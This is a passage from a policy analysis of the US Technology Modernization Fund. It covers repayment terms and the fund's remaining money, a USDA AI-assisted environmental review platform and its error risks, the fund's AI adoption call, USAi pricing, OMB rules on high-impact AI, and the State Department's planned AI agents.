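| 50% | $20 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| 75% | $30 million | $350 million | $800 million |
| 100% | $40 million | $400 million | No fixed limit |

Full repayment takes years to show much advantage over a 50 percent rate. After two rounds, which take at least five years, it has supported only a third more work. The reauthorization bill would let the fund invest until the end of 2032, enough time for roughly one complete cycle. With authority that lasts ten weeks, the repayment rate barely affects what the fund can do, because most repayments will arrive after the authority expires. Full repayment makes sense for a permanent fund, but Congress has not yet made the TMF permanent.

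The table's figures also hold only if agencies repay what they owe. CBO expects GSA to collect only $100 million of the $190 million outstanding, about 53 percent, because GSA has not been able to recover all of its past awards in full. If new projects promised full repayment but repaid at that rate, $200 million would support about $420 million of work, little more than if agencies were required to repay 50 percent and all did so. CBO's forecast covers older projects, and projects selected for their ability to repay may do better.

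### Full repayment and projects that save nothing

GSA's main argument for full repayment is that it makes the fund last. In GSA's *TMF strengthens longevity through enhanced repayment model* (2025), Greg Barbaccia, then Federal CIO, said the policy would turn "a finite appropriation" into a lasting part of the government's modernization strategy. The proposed $5 million for fiscal year 2027 strengthens this argument, since a fund that gives its money away cannot count on Congress to replace it. Stephen Ehikian, then GSA's acting administrator, was quoted by ExecutiveGov as also presenting full repayment as a message to agencies about where to focus. An agency that must repay every dollar has a reason to request money only for projects it really wants.

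The usual objection to requiring repayment is that many worthwhile projects, especially in security, produce no savings from which to repay. According to GAO, 37 of the 68 projects funded by June 2025 were expected to save nothing. One project at the US Agency for International Development was for "zero trust" security, in which a network checks every user and device, including those already inside it. It cost about $5.7 million and was expected to save $135,299, or roughly 2 percent of its cost. Such projects help prevent attacks, but that doesn't give agencies money for repayment.

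In the Technology Modernization Fund's 2021 guidance for the American Rescue Plan money, the Board first admitted that full repayment discourages some proposals.

The Board's approval record is consistent with the objection. From 2018 to 2020, when agencies had to repay in full, the Board approved 10 projects worth about $66 million. In 2021 and 2022, it approved 24 projects worth about $530 million. But the fund also had far more money in the later period, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from easier repayment terms.

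Agencies can still repay the fund when a project saves no money, because they repay from their existing budgets either way. They routinely pay for security that saves them nothing. Spreading the cost over five years helps an agency that badly needs a $10 million security upgrade.

The objection is stronger when the work also benefits other agencies. An agency that fixes a weakness in a shared system protects others that pay nothing toward the fix. If it must pay the whole cost, it will probably do less of this work than the government as a whole needs. Charging the other agencies fees can solve the problem for a service they buy, but fees are harder to arrange for protection they get whether or not they pay.

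It seems reasonable to ask an agency for full repayment when it replaces a costly old system for its own benefit, and to accept less for urgent security work or projects that mainly help others. The fund's written policy makes almost exactly this distinction. But the application form still favors full repayment, so an agency with a good security project that produces no savings may decide not to apply.

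### How much is left for fiscal year 2027

Posilkin said the fund already held $200 million in July 2026. This largely agrees with CBO, which estimated a balance of $200 million at the end of September. CBO's separate figure of $100 million is its forecast of what agencies would repay over several years after 2026.

Both figures are now too high for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1. CBO had assumed $40 million in new awards before then, but the fund announced about $83 million in September. Subtracting the September awards leaves about $157 million of CBO's $240 million starting balance, and about $117 million of Posilkin's $200 million if her figure still included the money for all four projects.

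Repayments would close only part of the gap. If the $100 million CBO expects arrived evenly over five years, it would add $20 million in the first year. The fund would then have roughly $137 million to $177 million for new projects in fiscal year 2027, before running costs. To have $200 million again, it would need agencies to repay much faster or Congress to appropriate more than the proposed $5 million. The fund could not start new projects after December 11 unless Congress extended its authority.

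## Permitting technology

Before a federal agency builds a road, approves a pipeline or lends money to a rural water district, it usually has to consider how the project would affect the environment. In its July permitting call, the fund offered to pay for the software agencies use for this. In September, the fund announced one such project, a $10 million system at the Department of Agriculture (USDA) that it expects to handle most simple cases almost immediately.

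### Reviews and permits

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970, requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of a proposed action before deciding whether and how to proceed. It applies to agencies' own projects and to many private ones that need federal money, land or approval. NEPA sets a procedure and leaves the decision to the agency, which may approve a harmful project once it has studied the harm. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) makes this explicit. It is the text behind a permitting law known as BAAJA, which President Trump signed on December 3.

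A permit is an approval under some other law, such as permission under the Clean Water Act to fill a wetland. A large project may need one environmental review and several permits from different agencies. The call used "permitting" for all of this work.

NEPA reviews come at three levels. The table follows the definitions in *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka, 2026), an analysis for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force.

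| Level of review | When an agency uses it | What the work involves |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | The action belongs to a category that normally has no significant effect | A check that the action fits the category, often with a short form |
| Environmental assessment | A significant effect is unlikely, or nobody knows yet | A shorter study, which can lead to a full one |
| Environmental impact statement | A significant effect is reasonably foreseeable | A full study with public comment, often lasting years |

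A "categorical exclusion" exempts a project only from the longer studies, so the name is slightly misleading. Staff still have to confirm that the project fits the category and check for "extraordinary circumstances." WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026) describes this second step as a threshold check on whether the exclusion is appropriate. For example, replacing a culvert is normally harmless, but may not be if a protected fish spawns beside it.

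The great majority of reviews are exclusions. In NEPATEC 2.0, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's collection of 120,000 review documents, Zapatka found that 91 percent of about 31,500 energy-related reviews were exclusions. The reviews that take years and make the news are a small minority. Software that speeds up exclusions can therefore help many small projects without helping a new transmission line.

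### Where software enters a review

Suppose a rural water district asks USDA for a loan to replace an old pipeline. The loan is a federal action, so USDA has to review the project. The district first describes the work and marks its location on a map. Good intake software would catch a missing answer immediately, but if the district applied on paper, it might not hear about the problem until weeks later.

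USDA staff then decide which level of review the pipeline needs, partly by comparing its route with maps of wetlands, floodplains and habitat. The Environmental Protection Agency's NEPAssist tool already checks a location against more than 50 layers of map data. A Fish and Wildlife Service system uses a fixed series of questions to determine whether a project qualifies for an outcome the Service has approved in advance.

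Someone also has to track who has the case and what is still missing. Many agencies do this with spreadsheets, email and phone calls, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025). If the pipeline crosses a stream, another agency may need the same information for a permit, and staff may have to type it in again because the two agencies' systems cannot exchange data.

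Agencies also lose information in drafting, because they usually publish a review as a PDF, without the map files and models behind it. The next team to study the same area may have to repeat the analysis. When a review calls for public comments, staff collect them, often through Regulations.gov, then sort and answer them. AI can group thousands of similar comments, which leaves staff more time to respond to the points people raise.

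### The 2025 memorandum and the Action Plan

The effort to modernize this software began before the current administration. In the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, Congress told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to study whether digital tools could reduce delays and make reviews easier for the public to follow. CEQ announced the result in *CEQ Releases Recommendations on Digital Tools to Modernize Environmental Reviews* (July 2024). It recommended common data standards, a common model for designing systems, shared tools and automatic data exchange.

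President Trump signed a memorandum, *Updating Permitting Technology for the 21st Century*, on April 15, 2025. He directed agencies to make "maximum use of technology" in reviewing infrastructure projects and told CEQ to write a plan for doing so. The plan had to include a road map for connecting agency systems into a unified data system, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Action Aims to Streamline Environmental Reviews Through Digital Modernization* (2025). CEQ set up a Permitting Innovation Center on April 30 to build and test prototypes, and issued the Permitting Technology Action Plan on May 30. The plan kept the core recommendations of the 2024 report, so the technical program continued after the White House changed parties.

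CEQ set four broad goals, which it calls service delivery standards:

- Agencies should track every review as a series of recorded steps, so that managers can see where cases get stuck.
- Software should handle routine steps under written rules, especially in simple reviews.
- Agencies should prepare reviews as structured data that other systems can reuse, with the traditional document as just one way of presenting it.
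- Agency leaders, applicants and the public should be able to see the current status of a review and an accurate schedule.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) then listed ten capabilities, called "minimum functional requirements," that agencies need to meet these goals. For each one, it describes a path from a basic stage to a "leading-edge" stage. The table summarizes these two stages for each capability, based on CEQ's *Minimum Functional Requirements and Implementation Paths*. An API (application programming interface) lets two programs exchange data without a person copying it.

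| Capability | Basic stage | Leading-edge stage |
|---|---|---|
| Data standards | The agency has matched its data to the standard | Systems read and write standard data through an API |
| Application data sharing | Applicants upload a file to a website | Application data move between agencies automatically |
| Automated screening | Tools support simple reviews with fixed rules | Tools work with application portals and support harder reviews |
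| Access to screening criteria | The decision rules are public | Outside software can use the rules and maps through an API |
| Case management | The system tracks the main milestones | Different agencies' systems work together |
| Map analysis | Experts keep their own map collections | Shared map data feed automated analysis |
| Document management | Each agency stores and labels its own documents | Agencies work on documents together, with AI support |
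| Comment analysis | Agencies test language software on comments | One shared service handles comments from start to finish |
| Administrative record | Staff file PDFs by hand | The software compiles the record as the review proceeds |
| Common services | Agencies have begun to merge or connect platforms | Most review services are connected or shared |

The rest of the permitting technology builds on the Council on Environmental Quality's (CEQ) *NEPA and Permitting Data and Technology Standard*. If one agency stores a project's location as a street address and another stores it as a shape on a map, neither can easily search the other's files. Agencies compare their data fields with CEQ's list and note what is missing. The standard does not require them to collect or report anything new, which makes it cheaper to adopt but leaves existing gaps in the data.

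About a dozen agencies named in an earlier permitting law had until August 28, 2025, to "adopt and begin implementing" the standard and the ten requirements. An agency could comply just by matching its data to the standard, assessing its own systems, sending CEQ an implementation plan and starting to carry it out. CEQ expected meaningful progress toward the next stage within six to nine months, and updates at least twice a year.

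CEQ left agencies to find the money themselves, telling them in its plan to "identify available resources" and to account for budgets and staff. The TMF call, a year later, offered one source of funding. Its timing suited projects that were ready to start, because the main permitting agencies had already written down what they needed to build.

The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) was also looking for products agencies could buy. In spring 2026, it opened its Permitting Innovators program with a NASA center that runs innovation contests. Companies, researchers and non-profits could submit existing tools until June 2. In *CEQ Opens Permitting Innovators Call for Solutions to Industry Partners* (2026), the council promised a catalog of qualified products and places for up to 50 of the highest-scoring tools at a July exhibition for agency leaders in Washington. In principle, an agency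 could have found a product at the exhibition and asked the TMF to pay for it in the same month, but it would have had very little time to compare products.

Congress has now given this work a legal basis. *BAAJA implementation* (Johansson, 2026) describes three deadlines that BAAJA sets for permitting agencies, covering how agencies define and maintain their permitting data, how key agencies assess their readiness, and what their systems must be able to do. The earliest deadline falls 60 days after enactment, or about February 1, 2027. An agency that put off the Action Plan for lack of money now has a statutory reason to seek funding.

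### What the permitting call would pay for

The call had two conditions specific to permitting. A project had to demonstrably advance the agency's work under the Action Plan. The agency also had to name the CEQ standards and requirements the project would address and explain how this would improve permitting for applicants and staff. A project that improved an agency's data could meet both conditions without shortening any review.

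The Technology Modernization Fund said it was particularly interested in five kinds of project, but agencies could propose others. All the examples in the table are hypothetical except the USDA project.

| Kind of project | In plain words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data modernization | Reorganizing old data, or adding software that translates it for other systems | A 1990s land database gets a translator so that other agencies can search its records |
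| New modular core systems | Building one main system out of replaceable parts to serve several bureaus | USDA merges ten review systems into one platform |
| Retiring or integrating old systems | Moving records and open cases out of an old system before switching it off | A bureau closes its own tracker without losing files that a court might later need |
| Middleware | Software that passes information between existing systems | When a wildlife agency finishes its consultation, the lead agency's case file updates itself |
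| Modular front-end tools | The screens that applicants and staff use | A developer logs in and sees which agency has the file and when it should finish |

Translation software and middleware are examples of the "lower-profile" work the fund wanted. Applicants never see them, and an agency head gets little credit for them, but they can be worth more than a new website, because a website connected to the same old databases lets people see delays without reducing them.

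The joint review with CEQ, OMB and the Permitting Council was meant to make TMF money complement other funding. Each office had information that the fund's small program office lacked. CEQ had written the standards and received the agencies' implementation plans, OMB knew the agencies' budgets, and the Permitting Council represented the agencies' views in carrying out the Action Plan. Without their input, the TMF Board could easily have paid for a tool that CEQ was already prototyping or that the Permitting Council had already funded at another agency.

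The arrangement also had drawbacks. Three offices had to coordinate within the 68-day schedule, and proposals that followed CEQ's plan closely probably had an advantage over ideas CEQ had not thought of. These drawbacks seem acceptable given the aim of making agencies' systems compatible, since even a very good system would add to the problem if it could not exchange data with the others.

### The Agriculture project

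The USDA project will replace ten environmental review systems, now spread across the department, with a single one. AI will pick out the applications that qualify for the quickest kind of review. The fund forecasts on its page "Consolidating 10 environmental review systems into one shared platform" that the project will save 1.8 million labor hours a year and process about 78 percent of fast-track applications in "near real time." Such reviews used to take weeks or months.

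Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer and a member of the fund's Board, told Will that USDA's agencies had come together on the project. He saw it as an example of solving common problems once rather than office by office.

The merger into a single platform became much easier on April 3, 2026, when USDA replaced seven agency-specific sets of NEPA regulations with one set for the whole department. The Forest Service, a USDA agency, says this reduced the volume of regulations by 66 percent. WilmerHale notes that when one part of USDA adopts an exclusion from another federal agency, the rest of the department can now use it too.

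USDA (2026) announced plans to hire a contractor for a platform called Environmental Review as a Service in a notice posted on January 14, 2026. The notice does not mention the TMF, but its description closely fits the funded project, and the two are probably the same or closely related. USDA planned to limit the competition to companies that already held a particular kind of agreement with it. If this is the same project, it had a design and a route to a contract about six months before the July call, which makes it a good example of what the fund seems to have meant by "shovel-ready."

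As the January notice describes it, the platform would work roughly as follows:

1. An applicant or a USDA employee enters the project and its location.
2. AI sorts the request into one of the three levels of review.
3. A "rules engine," which contains the NEPA regulations as computer logic, applies the legal tests.
4. The platform searches a library of exclusions and checks the location against map data, including NEPAssist.
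5. If an exclusion fits, the platform drafts the paperwork.

The notice lists these parts without specifying their order or how much each one decides. A rules engine gives the same answer to the same inputs, and staff can trace how it reached that answer. An AI model is better at reading a messy description in ordinary language, but its mistakes are harder to predict. A cautious design would therefore use AI to extract the facts and the rules engine to apply the legal test.

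### What 1.8 million hours implies

A full-time federal employee is paid for about 2,080 hours a year, so 1.8 million hours is a year's work for about 865 people, or closer to 1,000 after allowing for holidays and leave. The forecast implies that these reviews now take at least that much labor. The hours may include time spent by applicants and their consultants, in which case USDA's own savings would be smaller.

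The forecast's plausibility depends on how many applications USDA handles and how much work each one takes. The table gives combinations that would produce a saving of 1.8 million hours.

| Hours saved per application | Applications needed each year |
|---|---|
| 2 | 900,000 |
| 10 | 180,000 |
| 18 | 100,000 |
| 40 | 45,000 |

USDA runs large loan, conservation and forestry programs, so a high number of applications is believable. A saving of 40 hours on each would be more surprising, since simple exclusions should need little analysis. Processing times of "weeks or months" aren't evidence of heavy labor either, because a file can wait in a queue for six weeks and then take someone three hours. The near-real-time forecast refers to the wait and the 1.8 million hours to the work, so the platform could easily achieve one without the other.

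The estimated savings also depend on the baseline. RFD News' *USDA Finalizes NEPA Rule to Speed Project Approvals* reported that, according to USDA officials, the rule changes had already shortened reviews by as much as 80 percent. That is the officials' own upper figure, and it measures elapsed time, not hours of work, but it shows why a baseline from before the rule changes could be misleading. Suppose a review took 20 hours of work under the old rules, takes 8 now and will take 2 on the platform. The platform saves 6 hours, but measuring from the old rules would give 18.

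If the forecast is right, the investment comes to less than $6 for each hour saved in the first year alone. A return that high is a good reason to ask USDA for the number of applications, the hours per application and the date it measured them.

### What a sorting error would cost

A single error rate for the platform combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. The platform can send a harmless project into a longer review, which wastes time, or pass a project that needed a closer look, which could harm the environment and expose the approval to a lawsuit.

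Suppose USDA receives 100,000 applications a year, of which 90,000 qualify for an exclusion and 10,000 need more study. If the platform missorts 1 percent of all applications, it makes 1,000 mistakes a year, but the consequences depend on which group the missorted applications belong to.

| Where the 1,000 mistakes fall | Harmless projects delayed | Projects wrongly fast-tracked | Share of projects needing study that miss it |
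|---|---|---|---|
| All on harmless projects | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Evenly across all applications | 900 | 100 | 1% |
| All on projects needing study | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

USDA could truthfully report 99 percent accuracy in every row, but in the last row, one in ten of the projects that needed a study would not get one. Although that row is an extreme case, mistakes would probably cluster among projects that need a study, because these include the unusual ones, such as a routine repair next to a rare habitat. USDA should therefore measure separately how often projects are wrongly fast-tracked. Staff also make sorting mistakes, so USDA should compare that rate with the staff error rate on the same kinds of case.

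Before relying on the software, USDA could test it by running past projects from NEPATEC 2.0 through the platform and comparing the platform's choices with those the agency's staff made. Zapatka warns that the data are still limited for some key agencies, and the documents record only which level of review staff chose, not whether they chose correctly. For a fairer test, several experts could independently classify a few hundred difficult cases without seeing the earlier decisions, and USDA could compare their answers with those of the platform and its ordinary staff.

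People could also check the platform's decisions as it makes them. At 15 minutes each, checking all 100,000 applications would take 25,000 hours a year, which is the work of about 12 full-time employees and 1.4 percent of the forecast saving. Applicants might wait a day instead of a few minutes, but that is still much shorter than weeks.

USDA may not want to do this. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the department, said it no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and strong monitoring. Rojas was speaking about AI in general, not the permitting platform. His argument is weak for this project because a platform that saved anything like 1.8 million hours would free up far more staff time than the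 checks would use.

Under *H.R. 4503*, a permitting technology bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed, automated screening would also "assist frontline staff" in determining whether an exclusion applies.

Internal checks matter more now that BAAJA has limited lawsuits, because courts will probably catch fewer of the platform's mistakes than they would have a year ago. Challengers have 150 days to sue, down from six years, and must have commented during the public comment period, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Many exclusions go through without a formal comment period, so it is unclear who could challenge a wrong one. A court that finds a flaw can only send the review back to the agency for correction.

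### Whether technology is the bottleneck

The argument for investing in permitting technology is that it saves staff time and so should shorten reviews. Staff spend much of their time searching for data, checking forms, copying information and finding out who has a file, and software can do these things faster. But the time saved shortens a review only if the review was waiting for that work.

A full environmental impact statement may wait for a spring wildlife survey, a redesign by the developer or a decision by a senior official. Suppose one takes 24 months, of which 15 percent, or 3.6 months, goes to tasks that software could speed up. Halving the time for those tasks would shorten the review by 1.8 months, or 7.5 percent, which is a useful but modest gain. If a categorical exclusion spends five of its six weeks in a queue, however, software that can decide it on arrival would remove nearly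 all the delay.

The Permitting Council said in 2024 that confirming eligibility for exclusions and processing routine reviews could still take a lot of time, and that paper applications and antiquated systems made other permits needlessly difficult. CEQ found outdated and disconnected systems across agencies. These findings show that the software is poor and that staff waste effort on it, but CEQ's Action Plan does not estimate how much of a typical review's length comes from bad software. Agencies that run reviews through email and spreadsheets would struggle to measure this, because they can't easily compare the time a file spends waiting with the time someone spends working on it. CEQ expects case management systems to make that comparison possible, among other benefits.

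Evidence suggests that changing the rules and the design of reviews can also shorten them. USDA officials credited their reduction of up to 80 percent to new regulations, before the fund had announced any money for the platform. Zapatka found that "tiered" impact statements, which build on an earlier and broader study, are faster than standard ones for decarbonization projects, although agencies rarely use them. Agencies may choose tiering for projects that were easier to begin with, so the comparison does not prove that tiering saves time. Page limits that Congress set in 2023 are associated with a modest reduction in the length of impact statements for energy projects, but shorter statements do not necessarily take less time to complete.

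Critics of a technology-first approach point to staffing, litigation and the law itself. On staffing, the Federation of American Scientists' *Build a Better BAAJA* (2026) argued that if Congress wants agencies to do permitting well, it must authorize and appropriate enough money to restore their capacity. Software cannot walk a proposed route or negotiate with a tribe. But a staff shortage is also one of the best reasons to automate simple reviews, because staff can spend the time saved on exclusions on projects that need judgment. Those harder reviews will get faster only if USDA keeps the staff whose time it saves instead of cutting their jobs.

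Business groups put more weight on lawsuits. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026) blamed "permitting delays and endless lawsuits" for driving up the cost of infrastructure, but offered no figures. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo strongly critical of the bill, Bookbinder (2026) writes that plaintiffs always try to file as quickly as possible, which is a reason to doubt that the old six-year window for filing suit was itself a major cause of delay. The fear of being sued may still lead agencies to write longer reviews. Technology can help a little, because a complete and searchable record makes a decision easier to defend.

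BAAJA is probably the strongest rival explanation. The law shortens review times and narrows the criteria for requiring the fullest reviews, according to Planetizen's *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026). Bookbinder expected its NEPA provisions, including more exclusions and strict agency deadlines, to stop NEPA from causing delays, though he thought they would also make reviews largely meaningless. Opponents in Congress and environmental and tribal groups share his concern about weaker protection. If Bookbinder is right about the delays, the law has done much of what the Action Plan was meant to do through software.

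Under the new law, fewer actions will need any review, which reduces the hours the USDA platform can save, but more of the remaining ones may qualify for exclusions, which the platform handles best. USDA will also have to keep the software current with the law. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, eight months after the fund announced the project, to rewrite their procedures. A rules engine built on USDA's April 2026 regulations may need substantial changes before it has been in use for long. How easily staff can change the rules will be an early test of the design.

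The fund chose a USDA project where technology is a plausible cause of delay, since applications for simple reviews wait in queues for decisions that often follow fixed rules. Technology is a much less convincing explanation for delays to the large infrastructure projects that the 2025 memorandum emphasized.

The platform's effect will still be hard to measure, because USDA's reviews would probably get faster in 2027 without it. USDA could measure it by moving its ten systems onto the platform in stages and recording the waiting time and working time for each. If reviews speed up at the agencies that have moved but not at those that haven't, and both follow the same new rules, USDA can attribute the difference to the platform.

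## AI adoption in agencies

USDA's permitting platform would use AI within a single process. The AI call was broader and offered money for almost anything that would speed up an agency's use of AI, including work that involves no AI. Organizing old records would count as AI adoption even if an agency spent its whole award on it.

### Prepare, pilot, produce

The Technology Modernization Fund divided eligible work into three tracks called Prepare, Pilot and Produce. The State Department has done all three kinds of work.

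The Prepare track covers the data and equipment that AI needs. An agency might reorganize a database, build software that translates its contents for newer tools, or upgrade its servers. The *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026) describes an early project in which the department digitized and translated more than 115,000 documents and extracted the key data from them. The department credits the project with making its financial data 28 percent more accurate and letting it track more than $800 million in lease liabilities. It called the project a pilot because the work used generative AI, so the tracks can overlap.

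The fund wanted Pilot track projects to test tools under controls and at a realistic scale, using artificial data or real data in a closed environment. The State Department began testing StateChat, its internal chatbot, with about 150 people in 2024. The first version gave each user a single conversation, deleted it after 24 hours and took hours to process an uploaded document. Testers soon said they most needed document uploads and connections to the department's own data, so the team prioritized these.

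The Produce track is for regular use across an agency. The fund would pay to build generative AI into active work, such as routing tasks or managing cases, if the work was low-risk or ran on an "airgapped" system, one with no connection to outside networks. StateChat reached this stage after a five-month trial with up to 8,000 users and had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, as Smith (2026) reported in *State Department Publishes Generative AI Playbook Built Around StateChat Rollout*.

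State's experience also suggests how long adoption takes. Its playbook allows two to three years for groundwork on data and strategy, then two rounds of testing of four to six months each. Security approval for StateChat took about a year. An agency without that groundwork could not have had a shovel-ready Produce project in July 2026.

### Data, systems and small agencies

The fund named three obstacles to adoption, including data that AI cannot reliably interpret. For example, a database might record the status of a case as "3," a code that only a few long-serving employees understand. An AI model could misinterpret the code and give a fluent but wrong answer. The fund wanted answers that staff could trace to the underlying records, which requires someone to label and organize those records first.

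Another obstacle is that many agency systems are not ready for agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Kelly Fletcher, the State Department's chief information officer, wanted, for example, AI that would tell her how much leave she had and also submit her leave request in a separate system (Global Government Forum, *US state department looking to agentic AI to ‘take action’ for officials*, 2025).

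Submitting the request is harder because the agent needs access to the second system. If that system was built for human users, it may have no safe way for other software to make changes. It may also be unable to limit what the agent can do or record whether the agent or the employee took each action. The fund also considered agents used by the public. For example, a traveler might soon ask an AI assistant to file a complaint about an airline, and the agency's system would need to confirm that the assistant was acting for that traveler.

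The Department of Transportation's *AI Maturity Assessment* found that the department had a solid base of AI strategy and governance but lacked some of the core technical capabilities it needed to carry out its plans.

The last obstacle is that small agencies, such as some regulators, have limited buying power. A shared service can help them more than a grant-sized award for a custom system, because the cost of security checks and contracts does not fall in proportion to staff size.

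### USAi and its price

GSA's main shared service for AI adoption is USAi, a platform through which federal agencies use commercial AI models. According to FedScoop, Posilkin wanted the call to bring more agencies onto it. The platform's team worked with the fund on the call, and the fund listed USAi first among the federal tools that competitive proposals would use. The fund's staff also use it.

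GSA had tested demand among its own employees with a tool called GSA chat. According to a GSA evaluation, 3,959 employees used it in the first five weeks after its launch in March 2025.

GSA first offered USAi to other agencies for free but later began charging for it. The change matters most to the small agencies the call was meant to help. An agency could previously try AI on the platform without budgeting for it, but now has to plan for a recurring bill. If it uses TMF money to get started, it may be paying for the platform and repaying the fund at the same time.

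At an October 2026 event that Will covered, Natalie Buda Smith, director of digital strategy at the Library of Congress, said AI is "more like a utility than a capital investment." The TMF was set up to pay the large initial cost of replacing a system, after which running costs should fall. With AI, an agency may instead pay a modest initial cost and then a bill that rises with use.

Charging for USAi also gives GSA a financial interest in the outcome of the call. GSA administers the fund, its USAi team helped with the call, and agencies that win money may spend part of it on USAi. The Board, not GSA alone, recommends the projects, and a shared platform may well be the cheapest choice for a small agency. Still, the Board should ask applicants to compare USAi's price with the price of buying the same models directly.

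### The earlier AI call

The Technology Modernization Fund issued an earlier AI call in 2024, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which named the fund as a source of money for agencies' AI projects. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The table compares the terms of the 2024 and July 2026 calls.

| | 2024 call | July 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind it | Executive Order 14110 | America's AI Action Plan and Executive Order 14409, which tells agencies to deploy AI for cyber defense faster |
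| How it grouped projects | By the amount requested and the research already done | By type of work: prepare, pilot or produce |
| Typical examples | Chatbots, transcription, translation, summaries | Case management, task routing, systems ready for AI agents |
| User testing and safeguards | Every proposal needed a plan | The most competitive proposals would include them |
| Repayment | At least 50 percent | Full repayment preferred |

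The 2024 call was stricter about risk than the 2026 call. Every applicant had to explain how it would test the tool with users, reduce risks and measure success. Agencies proposing a pilot also had to show how they would comply with the executive order's safety and security requirements. In 2026 the fund instead gave an advantage to proposals that included user input and safeguards, although OMB's separate rules on AI still applied.

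The earlier call also had purchasing rules suited to a fast-changing technology. An agency running a pilot had to plan to award a contract within 75 days of asking for bids and to divide the work into periods of no more than 90 days. It would try several approaches at once and continue paying only for those that showed promise, so it could drop a poor product after three months. The 2026 call recommended modern development methods but set no comparable limits.

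The 2026 call was more useful to agencies at an early stage because they could request money for preparation.

The fund's first generative AI award was $18.2 million for StateChat, according to MeriTalk's *TMF makes first ever GenAI award to boost State Department diplomacy*. The fund then announced $13.8 million in July 2024 for two projects, one of them on AI governance at the Department of Commerce, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).

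### "High-impact" in OMB's rules

The fund used "high-impact" to praise projects that promised large improvements. In OMB's rules on federal AI, the same term refers to uses that could seriously affect people and therefore need extra safeguards.

The main rules for agencies' use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. The areas it covers include civil rights, privacy, health and safety, and access to housing, credit, education and employment, as ML Strategies explains.

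For these uses, OMB requires agencies to follow seven minimum practices:

- Test the AI before deploying it.
- Assess its likely impact, including on privacy and civil liberties.
- Monitor its performance and look for harm after deployment.
- Train the people who use it.
- Keep people in a position to oversee it and intervene.
- Give those affected a way to seek a remedy or appeal.
- Consult users and the public.

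Agencies had 365 days to document compliance, so the deadline passed in April 2026. They can waive a practice but must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Without a waiver, an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply.

M-25-21 replaced a Biden-era memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety. The new memorandum merged the two categories but still sets minimum practices. A companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, requires contracts that let agencies regularly monitor an AI system's performance and risks, as Hunton's *OMB issues revised policies on AI use and procurement by federal agencies* notes.

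FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably did not require the extra risk management. Hiring has a significant effect on people, but an agency can argue that its AI only supports a human decision and so is not the "principal basis" for it.

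A project can be high-impact in the fund's sense but not in OMB's, or the reverse. An AI agent that saves thousands of hours on password resets would impress the fund but probably fall outside OMB's category. OMB's category would clearly include a small program that decides which ten applicants lose a benefit, even though it would save little time.

The classification also depends on how an agency uses the AI's output, not on the technology (DLA Piper, 2025). StateChat is mostly a writing and research tool, but in 2025 State planned to use it to choose foreign service officers for the panels that review promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). Choosing panel members is much closer to an employment decision than summarizing a cable is, though it is not the same as choosing whom to promote. An agency therefore has to review a general-purpose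 chatbot's classification when it starts using the chatbot for something new.

### State's move from chatbot to agents

The State Department's new $17.3 million project would add AI agents to the tools StateChat already provides. According to the fund's description, quoted by Will, the agents would streamline the help desk and assist with research and scenario planning. Employees could also build their own agents. The fund says it is making a second investment because StateChat gave employees generative AI but no way to connect the systems they work in.

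State's own evidence supports that reason. In a 2025 survey, regular StateChat users who had saved no time cited weak integration with existing systems as one cause. An agent that works across those systems could address that complaint.

(Later documents may describe the project in different terms. In October 2026 State told employees to write "super intelligence" instead of AI in official communications, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.)

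The fund expects the agents, once in full use, to free up more than 100,000 hours of work a year on policy teams and at the help desk. It values the time saved at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. Dividing $15 million by 100,000 hours gives $150 an hour, which is high compared with two other federal estimates.

| Estimate | Hours saved | Value | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
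| State's AI agents, first year | 100,000 | $15 million | $150 |
| CDC's chatbot, to date | 41,460 | $3.7 million | $89 |
| StateChat, 2026 | Nearly 2 million | $94 million | $47 |

The CDC, the federal public health agency, published the middle estimate. The StateChat figures come from the Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*. The fund therefore values an hour at the State Department three times as highly in one forecast as in the other.

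The average of $150 per hour saved may be so high because the 100,000 hours is a minimum, or because the dollar figure includes time saved by employees who would otherwise wait for the help desk. Overseas diplomats' time is also expensive. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) put the full cost of an overseas Foreign Service position at more than $350 an hour, and a domestic civil service job at a fraction of that. If domestic time is worth $47 an hour, about a third of the hours saved would have to come from overseas diplomats to bring the average to $150. That share is believable for policy work but less so for a help desk.

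The second-year figure of $20 million raises a similar question. At $150 an hour, it would require saving about 133,000 hours. If the saving stayed at 100,000 hours, each hour would have to be worth $200.

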